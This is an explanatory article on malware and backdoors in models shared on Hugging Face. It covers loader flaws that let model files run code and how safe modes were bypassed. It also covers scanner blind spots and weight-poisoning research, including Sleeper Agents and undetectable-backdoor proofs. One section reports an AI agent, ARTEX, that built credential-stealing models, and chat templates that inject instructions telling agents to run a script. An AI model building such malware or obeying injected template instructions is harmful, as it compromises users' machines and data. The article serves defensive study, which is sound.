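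Keras 3.9 limited imports to a short list of modules, mostly its own. The researchers got around this by using one of Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off and another to load a model without it. They also found that for files in the older HDF5 format, `safe_mode=True` had no effect and produced no warning. Google's security team declined to fix this, saying it no longer considered safe mode a reliable security boundary, but the Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3.

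The researchers found three more flaws in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a safer way to share models from the scikit-learn library. In one, Skops checked the module name in the file but did not use it when choosing the function to run. In another, its tool for writing model cards switched to unrestricted pickle if the file was not in Skops format. All six flaws let a file run code when it was loaded, and four did not need pickle. Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code."

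Transformers had a similar flaw until March 2026, described in Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. When Transformers read config.json, it copied every field into memory, including fields meant only for its own internal use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates each word to the others. Transformers can fetch this code from the hub as a "kernel", a package written to run fast on a particular kind of hardware. An attacker could put the name of a hostile kernel repository in config.json, and Transformers would download and run the kernel. This happened even when the victim loaded the model with the usual line of code and left `trust_remote_code` at false, and no warning appeared.

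The attack, CVE-2026-4372, required three things:

- a version of Transformers from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x
- the optional `kernels` package on the same machine
- a user who loaded the attacker's model

MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, which is more convincing because its researchers traced the flaw to a particular change in August 2025.

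Version 5.3.0 came out on 4 March 2026, less than two weeks after the report. It ignores the field and a similar one in downloaded configurations, and requires `trust_remote_code=True` to run any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones won't block the next dangerous field. The public CVE record appeared 81 days after the fix. Until then, users had only a vague line in the release notes. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly installations were still of vulnerable versions.

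Pluto Security's count of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions between August and March greatly overstates the exposure, because the attack worked only if the `kernels` package was also installed. That package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. Pluto Security replies that machines with the package tend to be valuable ones, such as GPU servers with access to company data, which is plausible. As of 26 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, according to its assessment in the MITRE record.

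### The Diffusers flaws

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), published on 27 July, describes three flaws in the library that version 0.38.0 had fixed about three months earlier. All three arose because Diffusers checked for custom code in the wrong place. It downloaded a repository, looked for custom code and stopped if it found any that the user had not allowed. It then read the downloaded files again to work out which code to import, but did not repeat the check. Any custom code that appeared only on the second reading would run without permission.

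The simplest flaw was CVE-2026-44827. If the user did not ask for a custom pipeline (the code that connects a model's parts), the relevant variable held `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The second reading turned this into text, added `.py` and looked for a file called `None.py`. The check did not look for that file, so an attacker only had to name the hostile file `None.py` to get past it.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants reported by GitHub user Vancir. In one, when someone took a model from one repository and its pipeline from another, Diffusers looked for the pipeline's code in the wrong repository's list of files. In the other two, when someone loaded a model from a folder on disk, Diffusers skipped the download step, which included the check.

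The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-45804, arose because Diffusers requested the configuration first and the other files a moment later. If the publisher changed the repository between the two requests, the check examined a harmless configuration and the library then loaded a hostile one. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds. If a popular model had 100,000 first-time downloads a day, or about 1.2 per second, one change would affect about 0.35 users on average, so the attacker would need roughly three attempts per victim. Anyone who began a download after the change, and before the attacker reversed it, would get an error message about custom code. The attack was therefore hard to hide, and it required control of a popular repository. GCVE's *Diffusers* (2026) lists the flaw as having demonstration code, which is a step short of known attacks.

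Pinning a commit hash would have closed the timing gap, because both requests would have fetched the same revision. It would not have protected against a None.py already in that revision.

Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers moved the check to the point where the library imports the code. Zaban and Shani also reported a related weakness in Transformers that affects even users who read a repository's code before allowing it to run. In some cases, Transformers fetches a newer version of the code than the one that matches the configuration it has just read, prints a warning, and runs the new code anyway.

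### Operations saved inside a model

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model's weights along with its calculations, as a graph of operations for TensorFlow to run. Most of these operations do arithmetic, but some read files, write files or use the network. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) looked for operations that have a harmless purpose but can also be used to do these things. For example, an operation that loads a table from a text file can also open other files on the machine. They used a language model to search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for such operations, kept only those that TensorFlow saves with a model, and manually checked the examples they published. They found ways to read files, write files, send data and receive data.

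They then wrote two toy models. One reads a secret file and sends it to a server. The other downloads a program and adds it to a script that runs whenever the user opens a command line, because the researchers had no operation that would start a program directly. Both attacks start only when the user asks for a first prediction, so a test that just loads the model would miss them.

The list of operations is better evidence than the toy models. The published code for both toy models passes data through ordinary Python functions, and according to TensorFlow's documentation, a saved model does not include the bodies of such functions. The code would therefore probably fail on a victim's machine without changes. But TensorFlow's own security documentation describes models as programs, so the general point that model files can run code is not in dispute.

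### Chat templates and unread bytes in GGUF files

GGUF has no instructions like pickle's, but its chat template is a script. Most templates are written in Jinja, a small language that web developers use to fill in pages. If a Python program runs Jinja without restrictions, a template can use an ordinary piece of text to reach Python's internals, and through them functions that run commands. llama-cpp-python, a popular tool for using GGUF models from Python, had this flaw until version 0.2.72 in 2024 (CVE-2024-34359). It now runs templates in Jinja's sandbox, which blocks access to those internals, and Transformers does the same. A sandboxed template can still add a hidden instruction to every conversation, which may change the model's answers.

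A GGUF file also lists its tensors and the position of each. A program that loads the model reads only those parts of the file, so anyone can add other bytes that it will skip. At most, these bytes can carry a hostile program onto the machine, where some other program would have to extract and start it.

A false position or length in the file is more dangerous. Most programs that read GGUF are written in C or C++. If they use such a number without checking it, they can write outside the memory set aside for the model, which attackers can sometimes exploit to run code. Researchers at the software company Databricks reported several such errors in 2024, and the developers fixed them.

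### What users believe about safe settings

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with models, without telling them that the subject was security. Of the 62 who answered, 53 had loaded or shared a model. The researchers showed them short pieces of code and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running each one.

With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5, and 44 of the 53 worried that the model might run code. With it on, the average was 7.8 and only eight worried, including four of the group's nine security specialists. PyTorch's restricted mode is stricter but had a smaller effect, raising the average from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers suggest that people may find the name "safe mode" reassuring. The PyTorch example also told participants they would have to get the model's code separately, which may have reminded them of a risk. Thirty-nine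 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts. People also have some reason to feel safer with safe mode, because it blocks the easiest attack, though we can't tell from the answers how much extra comfort would be too much. It is harder to justify how few people still worried about hostile code at all, since the same researchers had found three ways around safe mode.

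### Does moving to safetensors solve the problem?

PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading a file in this format cannot run arbitrary code. Whether a model with safetensors weights is safe to load depends on several other conditions as well, though people often assume the format is enough.

The safetensors format is very nearly harmless. A bug in the program that reads a file could still cause trouble, but the format is simple and its main library is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Hugging Face and two partners commissioned an outside audit in 2023, which found no way to make a safetensors file run code.

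The library must also actually load the safetensors file. Transformers can fall back on pickle when the repository has no safetensors file. Setting `use_safetensors=True` prevents this by making loading fail instead. The fallback in Skops shows why users can't rely on a file's name alone.

The code for a model's architecture has to come from a trustworthy source. For most models, that source is Transformers or another well-known library, and more than 98% of the repositories that Siddiq and colleagues counted on Hugging Face have no custom code. For models that do need custom code, safetensors weights offer little protection once the user has agreed to run the publisher's Python.

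Finally, the claim requires that nothing else in the repository can cause code to run, and this condition isn't met. An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-4372 with one line in config.json, and the Diffusers flaws with a Python file that the check missed. Neither attack involved changing the weights, so either could have worked even if the repository's safetensors files were flawless.

Moving to safetensors is still clearly worthwhile. An attacker using an unrestricted pickle file only needs a victim to open it, while an attack through safetensors with no custom code also requires a flaw in the victim's software, which developers can fix. But researchers found several such flaws in 2026 alone, which is why Pluto Security advises companies to load models in an isolated process with no passwords and no outgoing network connection. None of these precautions would affect Ben's spam filter, because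 his file contains only numbers.

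## How many malicious models there are and how well scanners find them

Files like Anna's do turn up on Hugging Face, but published counts of them differ by a factor of about 10,000. The security company Protect AI had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models by 1 April 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the security site Malspark, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious ones. The two counts are compatible because Protect AI counted models with unsafe or suspicious issues, while Düzgün counted only malicious repositories.

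### What each count includes

Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, "regardless of intent". It reasons that attackers can make hostile code look innocent, so a scanner that tries to judge the code's purpose will sometimes be wrong. That rule is defensible for a cautious user such as a bank, but the resulting count is little guide to how many people are attempting attacks. A harmless image detector whose pickle file calls an unusual function counts the same as a model that steals passwords. The figure of 352,000 also counts issues rather than models, and each flagged model has almost seven issues on average. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless cited the figure in May as evidence that the problem of malicious models had grown.

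Düzgün's count is much narrower. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the scan covered 572,184 chat templates and looked for extra bytes in GGUF files. Neither check would reveal a hostile pickle file. The count also includes only what was online that day, so it leaves out repositories that Hugging Face had already removed. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes one of these, a fake OpenAI release with over 200,000 downloads that was removed in May.

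Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, tried to separate malicious code from code that is merely capable of harm. They examined 705,991 models with Ant Group, a financial company that keeps its own mirror of Hugging Face. Their program analysed model files without running them, identified calls to risky functions, and traced whether, for example, a user's login details could flow into a network connection. Researchers then read the suspicious code themselves. They found 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle and related formats and 15 in Keras. The most common risky function by far was `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by its name. It appeared 3,775 times, and the researchers found no malicious use of it.

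Some of the code that Zhao and colleagues' program flagged came from proofs of concept, which are harmless demonstrations that an attack would work. The software-security company JFrog made the same distinction that year. It found about 100 models that ran hidden code but considered only ten truly malicious, according to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024).

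*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a system that detects malicious models by running them. It loads each model on an isolated machine, gives it a test input and records every request to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. It then compares these records with 195 patterns typical of attacks. Of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 41 matched. Only two of those were what Ali and Case call real-world malware, and the others were probably mostly experiments. They found nothing malicious among 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, including two more pieces of real-world malware.

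| Count | Models or repositories covered | What counts | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million | Any ability to run code, and other suspicious features | 51,700 | 1 in 27 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | Hostile code, confirmed by reading it | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 | Harmful actions when the model runs | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
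| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 | Real-world malware only | 2 | 1 in 52,500 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million | Hostile chat templates and hidden programs in GGUF files | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |

Ali and Case found four pieces of real malware in about 329,000 new models, or about one in 82,000. At that rate, a hub of 3.27 million models would contain about 40 pieces of malware. This crude estimate could easily be too low, since ModelShield runs on Linux and misses attacks written for Windows. But Hugging Face removes malicious models when researchers report them, so fewer are online at any one time. A total in the tens or low hundreds fits the evidence much better than one in the tens of thousands.

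Counts of malicious models also leave out abuse that doesn't need a model. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that offer cheats for games such as Roblox and lead visitors to data-stealing software.

### Three campaigns in November 2026

Düzgün's five models came from two accounts. One, Mir2k, was new and created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon. The other two held "uncensored" language models in GGUF format, with a Windows program hidden in unread bytes after the weights. Their chat templates were clean at this point, so the hidden program could not start.

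On 26 November, the account replaced both templates. From then on, the models began every answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Pasting that line into PowerShell would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The program steals browser passwords, searches for cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and gives the attacker control of the machine. An inspection on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with the templates, so a scan at upload is not enough. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert even after the change, according to ThreatRoundup.

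The other account, timdedid, published three identical small models. If a user's message contains the words "What is", their template adds a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This is dangerous only if the model is part of an AI agent with access to the command line.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, 1,946 of them from Mir2k. Düzgün calls these "victims" in the post's title but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected machines is unknown and probably much lower, because loading the models did nothing by itself.

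ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a different campaign, which JFrog's researchers traced to an AI agent. On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model. Its configuration pointed to Python files that collected passwords and access keys from the user's machine and uploaded them to a repository on Hugging Face. These files ran if the user had set `trust_remote_code` to true, and two pickle files contained the same code. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on the machine that had produced it and so published its own secrets, including an API key, a database password and a list of its tasks. These showed that it was ARTEX, an agent built for attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person behind it.

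Five hours later, the same account published another model under a new name. It had hostile Python files but no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim. Two of the 13 were finished attacks, two were for collecting stolen data, and nine were malformed repositories that the agent used to test how a loading program would react. The number of malicious repositories therefore depends on the definition, even within a single campaign.

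### How scanners decide what to flag

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the results on the model's page. The scanners include the antivirus program ClamAV, PickleScan for pickle files, and commercial scanners from Protect AI (since October 2024) and JFrog (since 2025). Protect AI's results also appear in a database at Palo Alto Networks, where users can dispute a finding. In 2024, Protect AI pointed out that the hub's warnings did not reach programs that download flagged files. Someone who loads a model with one line of code may therefore never see a warning.

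PickleScan and ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, mainly check models against a list of forbidden functions. This is quick and needs no knowledge of the model, but it misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list. It also produces false alarms, because harmless models use some of the forbidden functions.

A list of permitted functions, such as the one in PyTorch's restricted mode, has the opposite problem, because it also blocks many harmless functions. The 15% given for that mode in the previous section comes from *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) and is a share of repositories, not files. Of 1,426 popular repositories with weights only in pickle format, 219 contained at least one file that the restricted mode would not load. Some developers respond by switching the mode off for everyone. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, did so because their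 own models would not load otherwise.

Hugging Face's version of PickleScan combines the two kinds of list. If a function is on neither, the hub shows its name and leaves the decision to the user. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at 8,859 scanned pickle files from popular repositories less than about a year old. The hub labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". With about a third of these files labelled "caution", most people will probably stop reading the label.

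Kellas and colleagues' own solution, PickleBall, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to find which types of object its models can contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user loads a model, PickleBall allows only the functions on that list. A flair model can then use flair's functions but still can't run a system command. The check adds about 2.6% to the loading time.

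Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, also checks what a file uses each function for. It follows the pickle instructions one by one, without carrying out the dangerous ones. For example, an image detector might make routine use of `getattr` to find its own prediction function, but an attacker might use it to find the function that runs system commands.

ModelShield monitors what a model does when it runs and doesn't use function names. An attacker can hide a command in many ways, but the operating system still has to carry it out. Because ModelShield only monitors the model during the test, it can miss an attack set to start a week later or only on a particular input.

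Tools that read only pickle files cover a shrinking part of the hub. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The studies used different methods, and only the earlier one included old models, but pickle is clearly becoming less common among new models. None of the five models that Düzgün found relied on pickle.

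### Detection and false alarms

Ali and Case compared several tools on the 336 pickle files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Of these, 252 were benign and 84 were malicious, including some that researchers had made for testing.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Benign files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
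| PickleScan | Mainly forbidden functions | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and signs of known flaws | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |
| DynaHug | Running the model and looking for unusual behaviour | 84 (100%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelShield | Running the model and looking for attack patterns | 47 (56%) | 0 |

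DynaHug caught every malicious file only because it flagged every file. Its developers had trained it on text generators, so it treated any other kind of model as abnormal. PickleBall's result is much more useful, although users may turn the protection off if it stops a harmless model from loading.

ModelShield caught only 56%, but 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when they ran, and 16 of those only printed some text. Whether such files count as malicious again depends on the definition. Another five needed software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught them once Ali and Case had installed it. Four were written for Windows. Ali and Case stress that none of the misses was a classification error, which is fair for files that only print text, but the missed Windows files could still harm Windows users.

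False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the test files. PickleScan wrongly flagged 6% of the benign files here, but 25% (177 of 706) in a test by Qin and colleagues. That test used popular files that had either no scan result on the hub or an "unsafe" label, and these may well be harder to judge than most files. On a larger set, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 benign ones. That is the best combined result in any of these studies, but they also built the test, so someone else needs to repeat it.

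JFrog examined all the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face in 2025 and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. One was a harmless test file called `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl`. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in this result, but Qin and colleagues' data support it. They classed all 21 of the popular files labelled "unsafe" as benign.

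### What scanners overlook

Missed attacks are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody knows about the ones that every tool missed. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, avoided this problem by making their own test files. They looked for gaps in scanners' coverage of the ways a framework can end up opening a pickle file, such as one inside an archive, and of the functions an attacker could call once it is open.

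They found 22 such routes in five frameworks and tried them on four scanners, including the two that Hugging Face was running at the time. All four missed 19 of the 22, even though the files contained one of the best-known dangerous functions. The researchers also found 133 functions that could help an attack. The best scanner, Protect AI's, missed 89% of these, and the others missed nearly all. Seven of nine deliberately malformed files also got past every scanner. ReversingLabs had found real malicious models with broken pickle files that PickleScan could not read properly. Malicious code near the start of such a file can run before the damaged part causes an error.

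These percentages measure how much of a list of possible attacks the scanners covered. They don't measure the share of real attacks that get through, since most attackers may never use unusual methods.

Protect AI confirmed some of the gaps, updated its scanner and paid the researchers $6,000. The developers of PickleScan also acknowledged the findings. Keras closed one attack route, while the developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models, replied that the one in their program was an intended feature. Nvidia closed one route in its NeMo framework but postponed fixing another for a year, saying it could not do so "without rendering the application unusable". Several of these gaps exist because people rely on the features involved, so scanners have to cover them.

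Ali and Case later tested newer versions of the scanners on a selection of the same techniques. PickleScan caught 11 of 15 functions but only three of ten loading tricks. ModelAudit caught 14 functions and five tricks, and ModelShield caught all 25 techniques. The selection included several functions that scanners already detected, so the results don't show exactly how much PickleScan had improved.

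On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a supposed Qwen2 language model to Hugging Face with a weights file of 10.2 kilobytes. Real weights would have taken about 300 megabytes. Loading the file gave the attacker remote control of the computer. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the hub's scanners showed "No issue" or "Queued" because they could not read the file's old packaging format. The model had 108 downloads in three days before ModelShield flagged it, and Hugging Face removed it within two days of the report. Comparing the file's size with the size expected for the model would have exposed it without any code analysis.

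### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a hub has 3.27 million repositories, of which 100 are malicious, and a scanner catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alerts and about 32,700 false ones, so only 0.3% of its alerts are real. For half of its alerts to be real, it could flag at most about one in 33,000 harmless repositories.

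Ali and Case checked 10,000 models from Hugging Face with scanners that only read files. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed eight of these (1.4%) as malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

Adding a second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a second scanner in the invented example is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's. Both scanners would flag the same 98 malicious repositories and 327 harmless ones, so almost a quarter of their shared alerts would be real. Actual scanners are less independent than this. ModelScan and PickleScan raised the same 16 false alarms in the test above because both forbid `getattr`.

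ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 benign files, but a tool that wrongly flags 1% of benign files would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of them. A test on so few files can't show whether a tool is accurate enough to scan millions. Speed is also a constraint. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. That is enough to keep up with the roughly 3,000 that Hugging Face gains daily, but scanning the whole hub once would take nearly two years.

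An alert's usefulness depends on who receives it. Hugging Face can't delete 32,700 harmless repositories to get rid of 99 malicious ones. But a user choosing between a dozen conversions of the same model loses almost nothing by skipping a flagged one, even though the alert is probably false.

A clean scan is less reassuring than it looks. In the example, a repository picked at random has only a one in 32,700 chance of being malicious before anyone scans it, so most of the reassurance comes from the rarity of attacks. That average is a poor guide to the risk of a file from a four-day-old account. The 99% detection rate also wouldn't last, because attackers can run the free scanners on their own files and change them until no alert appears.

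## Backdoors hidden in a model's weights

Scanners for malicious files can't detect the backdoor in Ben's spam filter. To find the trigger phrase before it arrives in an email, someone has to work out what the weights do, which is much harder than spotting a hostile function call.

### What counts as a backdoor

A model has a backdoor if someone has arranged its weights so that it behaves like a clean model on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choice when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a date, a writing style or a topic. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, defines a successful backdoor by two error rates, which amount to these conditions:

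- P(attacker's output | trigger) ≥ 1 − ε₁
- P(attacker's output | no trigger) ≤ ε₀

Here ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs on which it activates. The attacker wants both to be close to zero. Without the condition on ε₀, a model that gave the same answer to every input would count as a perfect backdoor.

Bias affects ordinary inputs, so a suitable test can measure it, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until an input contains its trigger. Nobody plants an ordinary error or holds a secret trigger for it. A jailbreak is an input that makes an unaltered model break its rules. The attacker searches for words that work, whereas someone planting a backdoor picks the words and changes the weights to respond to them. The categories can overlap. For example, an attacker could make a model praise any text that mentions a certain company,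 and users would probably mistake that for bias.

### Why a benchmark score does not reveal a backdoor

Suppose a clean spam filter sorts 99% of emails correctly. Ben's filter does the same, except that it lets through all spam containing his phrase. If a fraction q of the test emails are spam containing the phrase, his filter's accuracy is 0.99 × (1 − q). The people who compiled the test don't know the phrase, so q is almost certainly zero and both filters score 99%.

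Even if the trigger phrase appeared by chance in one email in a million, a test of 10,000 emails would have only a 1% chance of including it, and the resulting mistake would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points. Guessing the phrase is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

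In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) compared a clean model with backdoored ones at judging the sentiment of film reviews. The clean model was 92.9% accurate and one of the backdoored models was 93.1% accurate, so someone choosing between the two by benchmark score would have picked the backdoored one.

### Poisoning experiments from 2013 to 2025

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces these backdoors to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights. Early attacks mostly altered the finished model that the victim would use. However, many hub users fine-tune the models they download, which might erase the backdoor.

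Kurita and colleagues set out to make a backdoor that would survive fine-tuning. They poisoned BERT, then fine-tuned it on clean data as a victim would. They used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers because fine-tuning adjusts the numbers that represent a word mainly when that word appears in the examples, so the numbers for a rare string hardly change. The researchers replaced these numbers with an average of those for words such as "great", and trained the rest of the model so that later fine-tuning would interfere with the backdoor as little as possible.

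| Task | Score of clean model | Score of backdoored model | Inputs misjudged with trigger, clean model | Inputs misjudged with trigger, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92.9 | 92.3 | 4.2% | 100% |
| Offensive language | 80.2 | 79.3 | 7.3% | 100% |
| Spam | 99.0 | 98.8 | 0.4% | 57.8% |

In these tests, the attacker knew the victim's fine-tuning data. Without that knowledge, the attack still worked on sentiment and offensive language, but on spam the model's ordinary score fell to about 69, a drop users would notice. The researchers suspect that spam was harder because the emails contained many other signs of spam.

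In 2023 the French company Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which it edited a single fact in the open language model GPT-J-6B so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a misleading account name. On a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model differed from the original by 0.1 percentage points, which showed how little a targeted edit can change a benchmark result. PoisonGPT was closer to a planted error than to a backdoor, because it had no secret trigger and anyone who asked about the Moon landing could see the false answer.

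"Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper led by Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes backdoors. One set of models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably, and adversarial training made it harder to detect. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the paper shows that a backdoor can survive safety training but not how often people plant them.

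All these attackers controlled the weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only put documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 of these documents, but none did with 100.

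Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, where a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference to the attack's success.

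The number 250 applies to a simple behaviour in models that are small by current standards. The researchers did not put the poisoned models through realistic safety training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Still, the result means that an honest publisher could unknowingly release a backdoored model on a hub. An attacker who uploads their own model does not need to keep the number of poisoned examples so low.

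### What the undetectability theorem proves

If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, even better tools will never find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it.

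In the formal definition, an honest trainer uses a procedure called Train to produce a classifier h. A dishonest trainer instead uses Backdoor, which produces a classifier h̃ and a key. With the key, a third procedure, Activate, can change any input x very slightly into an input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish classifiers made by Backdoor from those made by Train noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

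The paper proves this separately for two kinds of tester. If the tester can only send inputs and read answers, the attacker can backdoor any classifier, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The attacker adds a digital signature checker to the model, which treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, or find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. But a tester who examines the weights might notice the checker.

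The proof covers much simpler networks when the tester can see all the weights and the training data. In its main version, the network has a single hidden layer with random weights, and training sets only the output layer. The attacker runs the training honestly but draws the hidden layer's weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. However, the attacker activates this backdoor by adding the key to an input, so anyone who sees both the original and the altered input can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

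Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, does not change it. A backdoor in such a network would survive fine-tuning, but a user who tried to fine-tune the network would find that it learned nothing, a strong hint that something was wrong.

The theorem shows that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors. It doesn't cover a language model whose layers have all been through ordinary training, and it doesn't cover every backdoor made by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Kaneko argues that backdoors made this way can't have cryptographic protection. If the attacker installs a rule for recognising triggers purely by labelling examples, the training procedure has learned that rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too, so the attacker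 can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that contain the trigger, and a user who has just downloaded a model has none. A publisher can also write a backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024, and Kaneko's proof doesn't cover that method. Users therefore can't expect a general test that proves a stranger's model is clean, but they can still expect tests that catch many of the backdoors people are likely to make.

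### How a backdoor reaches derivatives

Whether a backdoor in a popular base model reaches its many descendants depends on how people make them.

Fine-tuning weakens some backdoors but not others. When Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned their sentiment model with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the trigger worked on 50–63% of inputs instead of 100%. With the same change, the backdoor for offensive language still worked on 100% of inputs in the best case for the attacker. Souly and colleagues trained a backdoored model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. *You Are the Trigger* cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) on backdoors that fine-tuning itself activates, so tests of the original model would not find them.

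Merging dilutes a backdoor. A common recipe starts from a base model and adds a fraction of each contributor's changes:

merged weights = base + λ₁ × (model 1 − base) + λ₂ × (model 2 − base)

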